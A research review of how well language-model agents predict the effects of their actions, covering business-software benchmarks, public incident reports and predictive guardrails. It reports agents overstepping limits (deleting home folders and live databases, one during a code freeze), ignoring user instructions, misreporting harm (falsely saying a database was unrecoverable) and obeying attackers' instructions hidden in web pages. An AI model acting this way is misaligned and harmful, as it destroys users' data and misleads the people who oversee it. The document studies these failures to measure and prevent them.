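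In the forward predictions, the average overlap score was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5. Scores ranged from 22% to 32% for one action and from 13% to 15% for five actions. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly predicted too few changes. They missed, for example, the entry that ServiceNow adds to a table of performance measurements when somebody creates an incident.

In the inverse predictions, the same three models named the right tool about 80% of the time but got the whole call right only 18% to 28% of the time. Many errors were in identifiers. When a model gave the wrong user identifier, 73.5% of the time it had written the username instead of the database's code for that user. For incidents, the corresponding figure was 91.2%.

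### Are the models blind to dynamics?

The prompts described the tables and tools and gave some examples, but didn't include the workflows. Nothing in a list of tables implies that a fourth laptop lowers an employee's security clearance, so even a model that could apply any rule perfectly would miss this change, as would an experienced administrator from another company. The side effects missed in the forward predictions therefore can't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the models suffer from "dynamics blindness" and don't simulate the system.

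Another rule in the same environment is just as hard to guess. If an agent registers a server with a cost of $10,500, the system stores $12,575, because it multiplies the cost by 1.15 and adds $500. The tool's reply doesn't include the cost. An agent built by Gao and colleagues worked out the formula by registering equipment at several prices and reading the stored values.

The models also didn't receive the initial state before the first action, although a correct prediction has to include each field's old value. No model predicted the complete set of changes when given a single action, but the models did so in 10% to 19% of cases when given sequences of four actions. Gupta and colleagues suggest the missing initial state as a possible reason for this odd pattern.

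Exact matching understates the accuracy of the inverse predictions. A model that writes a username instead of a database code has identified the right person, even if the call would fail. According to its description, the tool for updating incidents accepts either an incident ID or the database's code, so some of the calls marked wrong might have worked.

In the forward predictions, however, wrong values lowered the scores only slightly. Nair and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Counting a prediction as correct if it named the right table and field, even if the value was wrong, raised the overlap scores by only 3 to 4 points. The models mainly struggled to predict which fields would change.

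The office tasks give better evidence of faulty reasoning, because agents with logs could see what had happened. In the clearance example, a log would show after the first assignment that the user's level had fallen to 2, which is enough to rule out the second assignment. Yet Sonnet 4.5 broke a policy in about half of the tasks it completed with logs. Gupta and colleagues report that agents generally didn't reason about violations or try to reverse them. This evidence is still mixed, because a log arrives only after the action and lists the changes without the rules behind them. A cleaner test would be to give a model the rules in advance and check whether it can apply them.

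### Predictions with and without the rules

Nair and colleagues, from ServiceNow and the Montreal research institute Mila, published such a test in May 2026. They built a training dataset, Enterprise Gym, and a benchmark, CascadeBench, both on live ServiceNow systems.

Enterprise Gym uses 64 fictional organizations in six industries, each with its own selection from a catalog of 1,596 kinds of business rule. Software made tool calls in isolated copies of these systems and used the platform's log to identify what changed. The researchers removed identifiers, noise and poor recordings, which left 27,243 transitions. Each contains the relevant state, the call, the change in state and the chain of rules that produced that change. The real platform ran every rule, so the data don't depend on a simulation of it.

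For CascadeBench, a language model invented a business domain, such as buying from suppliers, with up to ten tables, and wrote three to seven business rules that a single action would set off. These tables don't exist in real ServiceNow products, so a model being tested can't rely on having seen them in training. Software checked each rule and ran the action on the platform, then reset the system for the next case. The scoring leaves out timestamps, system identifiers and other bookkeeping unrelated to the business rules.

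Each model predicted the changes both with and without the relevant rules in its prompt. In a third version of the test, an agent started without the rules but could look them up. The table shows the overlap scores, including scores for three smaller open models the researchers fine-tuned on Enterprise Gym.

| Model | No rules | Agent looks up rules | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
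| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, fine-tuned | 10.6% | 21.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 12.2% | 12.5% | 41.3% |

Missing rules and faulty reasoning both lower the scores. Giving GPT-5 the rules raised its score by 32 points but left it 58 points short of a perfect score. With the rules, GPT-5 reaches 61.5% if the scoring counts only tables and fields, not values. So about 20 of the 58 lost points come from wrong values, and the other 38 from missing or invented changes.

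The researchers also divided the changes into three tiers by what determines them:

- **Tier 1:** The table's own definition determines the change. For example, a new user account is active by default.
- **Tier 2:** Business rules determine the change, often through a chain. For example, raising an incident's priority starts a timer and creates an escalation record.
- **Tier 3:** The result also depends on how the platform executes the rules. The benchmark tests one such case, in which several rules write different values to the same field.

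The next table gives the range of scores for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

| Tier | No rules | Agent looks up rules | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56–58% | 63–66% | 63–68% |
| 2 | 0–4% | 62–65% | 64–69% |
| 3 | 0% | 47–55% | 56–60% |

These scores are higher than those in the previous table because the scoring is more lenient. It ignores values for tiers 1 and 2, and it ignores dates and references to other records for all tiers. The columns can still be usefully compared. Without the rules, the models could predict many default values but almost none of the changes that depend on business rules. The changes in the clearance example depend on such rules, so Gupta and colleagues' models would probably have missed them however well they could reason.

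### Errors with every rule in view

Nair and colleagues examined two cases by hand to find out why models fail even when they have the rules. In one, the action marks a supplier's invoice as fully matched, which triggers six rules that make 44 changes to the invoice, the purchase order, the individual items, the approvals and the payment. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly, so its overlap score was 15/51, or 29%.

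The model predicted 12 of the 16 changes made by the first two rules in the chain, but only 3 of the 28 made by later rules. When two rules wrote to the same field in turn, it predicted only the first value. This is the third source of error described at the start, where a model has the rules but fails to apply them in sequence.

The model also tended to miss new records. Creating one record fills in 7 to 12 fields, and the log counts each as a separate change, so missing one record lowers the score a lot. The model also usually predicted that a rule would affect only one record per table. When a rule looped over every item in an order, the model predicted a change to only one item.

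Two cases are too few to show how common each mistake is, but they suggest that longer chains are much harder to predict. The clearance example has only two workflows, so a model that was given both might well predict the outcome. A company with dozens of interacting rules would be harder to predict, even for an agent that could read them all.

Tests outside business software reveal similar problems. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gave models the full Python code of small services, such as a bank ledger or a file system, along with a record of earlier calls and one change to the code or stored data. The models had to predict the replies to 40 later calls. In one case, a service limits how often requests can be made, and the edited code makes it reject any request with an amount of 1. Each rejection leaves a counter lower than it would have been, which also changes the replies to later requests.

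Zhang's main score covers only the replies that the edit alters, since a program that ignores the edit gets 76% of all replies right. The four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, predicted 54% to 62% of the altered replies when the prompt contained the correct replies to recent calls. When the prompt contained the models' own earlier predictions instead, they got 25% to 33% right. Some of this difference comes from copying, since repeating the latest reply to the same call scores 19% if the earlier replies are correct but 2% if they are the model's own predictions. Even so, the result suggests that an agent should check the state between actions.

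*ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested how well seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, predict what an action will change in programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. When the program and the rules it contains were hidden, the best F1 score was 30%. Showing the program raised every model's score by 22 to 52 points, but the best still reached only 55%. The test had just 17 items, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is the same as in CascadeBench and suggests that newer models still have difficulty applying rules they can see.

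### Learning the rules or looking them up

A company could fine-tune a model on records of its own system, so that the model learns the system's rules from their effects. After Nair and colleagues fine-tuned them, Gemma 4 31B scored 91.6% and Qwen3.6 27B scored 82.0% on test data from Enterprise Gym, which resembled their training data. On CascadeBench, the same models scored only about 41% and 40%, which was 3.3 and 1.5 points higher than before fine-tuning.

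The prompts in all of these tests included the relevant rules, so the drop can't be due to missing rules. The models seem to have learned patterns common in Enterprise Gym more than a general ability to apply new rules. CascadeBench may also be harder for other reasons, such as its unfamiliar tables, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of new rules alone. Qwen3.5 27B is a partial exception, since fine-tuning raised its CascadeBench score from 40.4% to 50.9%.

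When the prompt contained no rules, fine-tuning raised the three models' scores by about 9 to 11 points on World of Workflows, but by less than 3 points on CascadeBench. This is probably because World of Workflows contains many standard ServiceNow tables, which behave much the same way in every company. Training can teach a model this shared behavior, but not a rule that exists only in a company it has never seen.

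An agent can instead read the rules when it needs them. Nair and colleagues' lookup agent has one tool, which queries the ServiceNow database, and can call it up to 15 times per prediction. To predict what will happen if somebody raises an incident's priority, for example, it can fetch the business rules for the incident table, the incident's current values and the definitions of the response timers. It then works out which rules would run and lists the changes they would make, without carrying out the action.

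On CascadeBench, a query tool for looking up the rules raised the four largest models' scores from about 10% to between 30% and 32%, which is 8 to 10 points below their scores with the rules in the prompt. The smaller models used the tool less reliably, and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing from it. On World of Workflows, looking up the rules raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 32% to 44% for one action and from 12% to 19% for five.

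Those gains count against another of Nair and colleagues' inferences, that reasoning rather than missing information held Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 back on World of Workflows. Looking things up would not have helped Sonnet 4.6 if it already had the information it needed. The researchers based their inference on the two models scoring about as well on World of Workflows without the rules as on CascadeBench with them, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

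An agent needs permission to read a platform's rules, and companies often restrict this. The relevant rule may also be hard to find. When Gao and colleagues' agent searched the platform's scripts for the rule that alters hardware costs, it found nothing and had to rely on its experiments. If two rules run at the same time, the agent may not be able to tell from their text which will finish last. Nair and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of ServiceNow, ran all their tests on that platform. Rules may be harder to read on other platforms.

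Learning from results can fill some of these gaps. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which a change to one program breaks others that depend on it. They executed many code changes in test systems, restoring the earlier state each time, and fine-tuned small language models on the outcomes. When predicting which components would break in new artificial systems, the trained models averaged an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for a program that follows recorded dependencies. The program did better where the record was complete, while the trained models caught failures caused by unrecorded dependencies. An agent could therefore read the rules it can find and use a trained model to warn of effects those rules don't explain.

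A model that learns from results also has to notice when the rules change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests this with hidden rules that change partway through a task. In one production-scheduling case, GPT-6 Sol correctly identified which factors mattered after the change, but it still assumed the old direction of the effect for one of them, even after running experiments that varied only that factor.

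## Damage to files and systems in real use

Benchmarks show that language models often mispredict what an action will change, but an agent can also do damage that it predicts correctly. Suppose a user asks an agent to archive some old files and the agent deletes them. A more accurate model of its actions' effects would correct the mistake if the agent expected the files to survive, but not if it misread the request as an instruction to delete them.

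### 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues, who built the YoloFS file system, gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

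The researchers first labeled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not shown to have harmed anyone.

The next table covers the 207 incidents and attacks. Each row leaves out reports that lack the information it needs, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

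| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files wrongly, 44%; deleted files, 39%; leaked secrets, 17% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened, 68%; recognized the harm and apologized, 21%; made false claims about it, 11% |
| Did the user notice? | Immediately, 83%; later, 10%; not at all, 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily, 31%; with substantial effort, 29%; only partly, 17%; not at all, 23% |

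In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, for example to system files or personal documents. Of all the losses, 40% were at least partly permanent.

The 68% figure shows that agents seldom notice the harm they do, but it doesn't measure how much of that harm comes from wrong predictions, because an agent also continues if it predicted a deletion and considered it acceptable.

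### Overlapping causes

Zhong and colleagues found the model at fault in 168 of the 290 reports. The program that runs the model's tool calls contributed to 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105. Many reports have several causes. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers allow this partly because it saves time.

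| What the model did wrong | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action, of which: | 130 | |
| – wrong goal | 76 | Deleted a folder when asked to rename it |
| – wrong scope | 50 | Deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created |
| – incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiped a drive because of misplaced quotation marks in a command |
| Didn't follow an instruction | 56 | Ignored a project rule that it had acknowledged |
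| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Obeyed text hidden in a web page |

The counts for the three kinds of wrong action add up to 153, so some of the 130 reports have more than one label. If every report has at least one label, then between 103 (130 − 27) and 126 (76 + 50) involve a wrong goal or scope. In the remaining 4 to 27, incorrect tool use is the only fault.

Incorrect tool use is the category closest to misprediction, but the two don't match exactly. An agent may delete too much because it misunderstood the request or because it didn't expect its command to affect so many files, and either error could count as a wrong scope.

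### Losses that began with a wrong prediction

An agent's earlier actions sometimes reveal what it expected. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for coding agents, describes a GitHub issue from November 2025 in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. The agent later tried to remove this folder with `rm -rf ~`. In a Unix shell, however, an unquoted `~` stands for the user's home folder, and the shell replaces it with that folder's path before `rm` starts:

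```
what the agent wrote:   rm -rf ~
what rm received:       rm -rf /home/user
```

The command deleted the user's home folder. The agent was right that a folder named `~` existed, but it didn't account for the shell expanding `~` to the home folder's path. Listing the files first would only have confirmed that the folder existed. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the intended folder. Zhong and colleagues' entry for the same issue gives a slightly different command but also attributes the loss to the shell's expansion.

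In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini correctly reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini didn't detect the failure and went on to move the files.

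The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Each move replaced the file moved before it, as in the earlier `mv` example with a missing folder. Gemini's error was about the state of the file system, so checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

Gemini's later explanation, quoted in a comment on anuraag2601's Hacker News thread *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, was only partly right. Gemini now wrote that creating the folder had probably failed, but it still left out that each move had overwritten the previous file. Instead, it wrote that its commands had sent the files "to an unknown location".

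Zhong and colleagues' list contains three more losses in which the purpose of the commands suggests what the agent expected:

- An agent copied 110 legal documents from a folder linked to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty, because the files on the computer were only placeholders for contents stored online.
- After a user interrupted an agent, its shell lost track of the current folder. A command to delete everything in a build folder ran in the project's main folder instead.
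- An agent removing extra working copies of a project followed links inside them and deleted folders in the user's Windows profile.

In the iCloud case, the agent needed to know what an empty file meant in that folder. Comparing the copies with the originals wouldn't have been enough, because both were empty on the disk.

### Losses with other or unknown causes

In a similar loss in December 2025, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` while cleaning up an old project and deleted most of the user's files. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later diagnosis that the agent had "accidentally included" the home folder, but this doesn't explain why the agent did so. It may have misunderstood `~/`, or it may have known what `~/` means and added it by mistake. A separate effect model that checked the finished command could have caught the error in either case.

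*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which an agent running on Claude in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a company, PocketOS, during a migration. The agent didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion, which also removed a backup on the same storage volume. The paper doesn't report what the agent expected. The agent mispredicted the effect if it thought it was deleting a test copy, but if it knew the database was live, it misjudged what it was allowed to do.

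*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) describes a clearer case of a broken instruction. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. The freeze prohibited the deletion whether or not the agent accurately predicted the result.

The agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that the database could not be restored. Lemkin found that it could, as ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* recounts. An agent's statements after a loss are therefore weak evidence of what happened, and even weaker evidence of what it expected beforehand. A language model can write a plausible explanation from the log without a record of any earlier prediction. A prediction the agent writes down before acting would be much better evidence of what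 it expected.

### How much better predictions could prevent

Incorrect tool use appears in 27 of the 290 reports (9%) and in 21% of the 130 wrong actions. Wrong goals and scopes appear in about four to five times as many reports. Better knowledge of effects could have prevented many of the tool errors, as well as any scope errors in which a command affected more than the agent expected. Nobody has counted those scope errors separately.

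Accurate predictions might also help in some of the other cases, but only if the agent or another program compares them with the request. For example, an agent that deletes a folder instead of renaming it can probably predict that the folder will disappear, so a check would have to detect that the user wanted to keep the contents. Even reliable information may not be enough. In the YoloFS tests, Claude Code saw harmful file changes and still accepted them in 3 of 11 tasks.

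In 31 reports, the agent asked the user to approve a command whose effects were hard to judge. A predicted list of the files the command would change might have led the user to refuse. These reports may overlap with the 27 tool errors, so adding the two numbers could overstate the benefit of prediction.

These shares are rough because they depend on what users wrote. A user who finds a folder missing often can't tell whether the agent meant to delete it. The counts also include the 83 weaknesses that weren't shown to have harmed anyone.

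### Completed tasks with harmful side effects

Controlled tests can measure side effects that users might never report. In *VERIHARM-BENCH* (November 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how often agents complete a harmless task but cause harm in the process. They started with 200 tasks that require a shell script. A language model slightly changed each request, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a program to detect a particular harm.

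Another agent then attempted the changed task. The researchers kept the task if this agent passed the original test and caused the harm. Otherwise, the language model revised the request and the harm test, with up to five attempts in all. Two language models scored the quality of the 1,046 resulting candidates, and the final benchmark contains the best 150.

In one task, the agent must add the contents of one file to another and renumber the lines. The changed version also requires a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same lines twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

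The researchers tested four models that had played no part in building the benchmark. Each attempted every task once.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which other agents had already caused harm. Some tasks may also be flawed. Three people reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks, and a majority judged 84% of those valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly. Each test also misses any other harms, because it checks only the final state for one specific harm.

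The benchmark doesn't record what the agents expected. The agent that emptied the source file did so on purpose, to avoid adding the lines again, according to a comment in its script. It predicted the effect correctly but didn't treat the file as something to preserve. In another task, an agent's backup script followed a link and copied a file of passwords into the backup. The agent may not have foreseen this.

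### Acting beyond the request

Qu and colleagues tested agents in 500 scenarios where the user's request is harmless but the agent has opportunities to go beyond what the user has permitted. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. One of them is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

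The researchers ran about 7,500 trials with four agent programs and six models. They used fixed rules to check the agents' commands and the files before and after each run. The table shows how often agents exceeded their permission, for the three models tested in all four programs.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
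| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

The rules probably overstate the rates somewhat. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every violation, but that about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program it ran in, although its knowledge of commands was the same in each. The surrounding program can therefore make a large difference even when the model's implicit knowledge of its actions' effects stays the same. OpenHands, which had the lowest rates, tends to ask the user before continuing.

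In a second experiment, Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios, with and without a paragraph in the request stating what the user permitted. The files and the rules for judging the runs stayed the same. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7.

The paragraph didn't teach the models what `rm` does, so most of the difference probably comes from how they understood what they were permitted to do. It may also have hinted that certain files were important, which is information about the state. The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark (2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6), where the researchers varied several other features at the same time.

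Companies have since released newer models than those in either benchmark, and the rates for these may differ.

### Why reports can't give a failure rate

A larger collection of reports has the same limits as the first. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use, rating 326 of them high or critical in severity. Systems stopped working properly in 411 cases, users lost data in 170, and security was weakened in 101; some cases had more than one of these effects. More than 65% of the failures occurred while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

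Most of the categories in this study describe what an agent did, not why. The 134 "destructive operations", for example, could include both mispredictions and deliberate deletions. One report from September 2025 involves both a broken instruction and a wrong prediction. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent broke this instruction by changing a settings file, which stopped the system from starting. It also added a software library without checking that the service's platform supported it, and the service crashed.

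In another report, an agent set up a database on Microsoft's Azure cloud for 35 megabytes of data and chose a version that cost $375 a month. Six months later, the user received a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30. Comparing files would not have revealed this expense. The agent may have correctly predicted which database it would create without considering the price.

The 547 confirmed failures make up 3.3% of the issues searched, but agents don't fail in 3.3% of tasks. People open an issue when something goes wrong or when they want a change, so the collection leaves out nearly all successful work. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

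reports = runs × rate of harm × share of harms reported

Only the number of reports is known, not the number of runs or the share of harms that users report. Zhong and colleagues found 158 incidents with confirmed harm. If these came from 10 million runs and users reported one harm in 100, the rate of harm would be about 0.16%. If they came from a billion runs and users reported one in ten, the rate would be a thousand times lower. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and we can't tell from the reports which is closer to the truth.

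The same problem affects comparisons between products. Claude Code has about three times as many reports as Gemini in Zhong and colleagues' collection, but it may have more users, or users who are more likely to post on GitHub. The shares of different causes may also be distorted, because people are more likely to notice and report a wiped drive than a wrong value in a settings file.

To measure how often agents cause damage, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary agent sessions, a record of every change, and a judgment of which changes were harmful. They would also need a record of what the agent predicted before each action to find out how many of the harmful changes came from wrong predictions.

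## Whether predicting consequences makes agents act more safely

An agent that foresees that a command will delete a file can choose a different command. Researchers made this case for software agents long before language models could use tools. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a "softbot", or software robot, whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that it hasn't backed up. They propose giving the agent explicit rules for what each action changes, so that it can reject any plan that would destroy something the user wants to protect.

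### Protecting facts in a plan

Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of constraint. `dont-disturb(C)` forbids the agent from making C false at any point in its plan. The weaker `restore(C)` lets the agent make C false temporarily if it makes C true again by the end, for example by decompressing a file, searching it and compressing it again. The user's request takes priority over a `restore` constraint but not over a `dont-disturb` constraint.

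Write s₀ for the state at the start and sⱼ for the state after the j-th action. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every object x and every step j,

if C(x) is true in s₀, then C(x) is true in sⱼ

The agent therefore has no duty to repair existing violations. Constraints can also never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

In their main example, the constraint is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The planning program considers `rm paper.tex`, and there is no copy of `paper.tex` on tape. It compares each effect of the action with the constraint and finds a conflict. It then has four options:

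- Ignore the effect if it was already true at the start. Here it wasn't, because the file exists.
- If the effect is conditional, make its condition false first. This doesn't work for `rm`, which deletes the file in any case.
- Satisfy the constraint in another way, here by copying the file to tape.
- Leave the action out and look for another plan. If there is none, refuse the request.

With `mv report.txt archive`, the second option would work, because the agent could first rename the older report in the folder.

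The comparison is fast, but the guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every effect is predictable and listed in the action's description. If the description of `mv` omits overwriting, the planning program finds no conflict and approves the command. Weld and Etzioni end by asking how to relax these assumptions.

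### From a prediction to a safer action

A prediction can prevent harm only if it includes the harmful change, the agent or another program recognizes that change as harmful, the agent chooses differently as a result, and the new choice is safer. In Weld and Etzioni's planning program, the last two steps follow automatically because it can't select a plan that breaks a protected condition.

A language model agent can fail at any of four steps. It may not know that `mv` overwrites files. It may know this but mistake the older report for a useless draft. It may notice the problem and continue anyway. Or it may delete the older report to avoid overwriting it. If the agent got each step right 80% of the time after getting the earlier ones right, prediction would prevent only about 41% of the harms (0.8⁴).

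A predictive guardrail forecasts an action's consequences before the action runs, then warns the agent, blocks the action or prompts the agent to revise it. Most tests of these guardrails compare only final results, so they can't show which of these steps worked.

### SafePred

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes SafePred, a guardrail meant to predict delayed harm from the actions of agents that operate computers. For example, an agent might change a computer's main Python version to get one project running. This seems harmless at first, but other programs that need the old version stop working.

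A language model first turns safety documents into a list of policies. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a second model receives the action, the policies, a text description of the screen, the agent's plan and its recent steps. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then names any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is low enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent receives the prediction and an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

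The tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and WASP tests whether an agent obeys attackers' instructions planted on web pages. Both HarmonyGuard and SafePred give the agent feedback, but HarmonyGuard judges the proposed action without predicting its consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: also completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: also completed task |
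|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 15% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92% | 14% | 89.3% | 58.3% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 23% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99% | 34% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from prediction. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, and an agent can recognize a planted instruction without forecasting much. When the guardrails labeled individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The much larger difference in completed tasks may therefore come from SafePred's advice and revised plans.

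The OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, such as storing a password in plain text, are a better test of prediction. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these with SafePred, the same as its figure for all OS-Harm tasks. But the paper's other percentages fit a split into 56 tasks with immediate risks and 44 with delayed ones, and imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 (25%) with SafePred. It completed 10 without a guardrail, but SafePred reduced the number of tasks with policy violations from three to none. Without SafePred's long-term forecast, the results were the same as with no guardrail. This suggests that the forecast helped, but the difference is only a few tasks.

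SafePred also did worse when another group tested it. In *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it flagged only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs, depending on the benchmark, and took at least seven seconds per check. The group's own guardrail, also called DreamGuard, is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and estimates risk from a predicted next summary. It takes about 25 milliseconds per check and flagged 74% to 96% of unsafe runs, but it also flagged 29% of safe runs on one benchmark. Its summaries are lists of numbers, so a person can't read them to see what harm it predicts, such as the loss of a particular file.

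### Learning hidden rules with WorldAbduct

Gao and colleagues' agent, which worked out a hidden pricing rule on ServiceNow by experiment, combines two systems, E-Ledger and WorldAbduct. E-Ledger translates company policies into code and checks every proposed action against them. The code can approve the action, block it or require more information. E-Ledger also records the current state and any hidden rules that WorldAbduct has learned.

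Before each action, the agent predicts which database fields will change. Afterwards, a language model examines the whole run for unexplained changes, such as a field that was false early on and true later, and suggests a hidden rule. Another model then tests the rule in a fresh environment, using up to 50 actions. Of 64 tests, 50 confirmed the rule as suggested, eight led to a corrected rule and six were inconclusive. WorldAbduct stored 54 rules. Gao and colleagues compared them with the real workflows and found that 49 were fully correct and five left out some conditions.

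The table shows how often agents completed tasks in World of Workflows without breaking a policy. MemoHarness is another method of improving E-Ledger from experience, but it doesn't test hidden rules.

| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger alone | With MemoHarness | With WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 35% | 30% | 65% | 75% |
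| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

There were only 20 test tasks, and WorldAbduct's lead over MemoHarness was 1 to 3 tasks. Its lead over the plain agent was 6 to 11. E-Ledger alone clearly helped only with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it checked every action against the policies. A policy check can't catch a violation if the agent is wrong about the current state.

Gao and colleagues also tested the finished system on GLM-5.3 Flash with parts removed. Safe completion fell from 75% to 40% without the learned rules and to 70% without the policy code. Storing suggested rules without testing them lowered the share of runs that broke no policy from 95% to 85%. These results are good evidence that accurate knowledge of hidden effects can make an agent safer, at least when other software compares those effects with clear policies.

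The test tasks were new variants of the same ten types that WorldAbduct had practised on, so the learned rules were likely to be relevant. An agent facing a new kind of task might need rules that it hasn't learned. The complete system also cost 2.2 to 4.8 times as much per task as the plain agent, not counting the experiments.

### Optional forecasts and enforced checks

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate the steps between prediction and action. They compared three arrangements:

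- The agent acts without an external forecast.
- The agent can request a forecast of an action's risks, and decides what to do with it.
- A guardrail forecasts the risks of each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then proposes a new action, which the guardrail checks again.

Four models acted in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with limits on which tools, records and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. In the main comparison, each model also made its own forecasts. The HarnessAudit safety score runs from 0 to 100, and the IS-Bench figures are the percentages of tasks completed with confirmed safety.

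| Acting model | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

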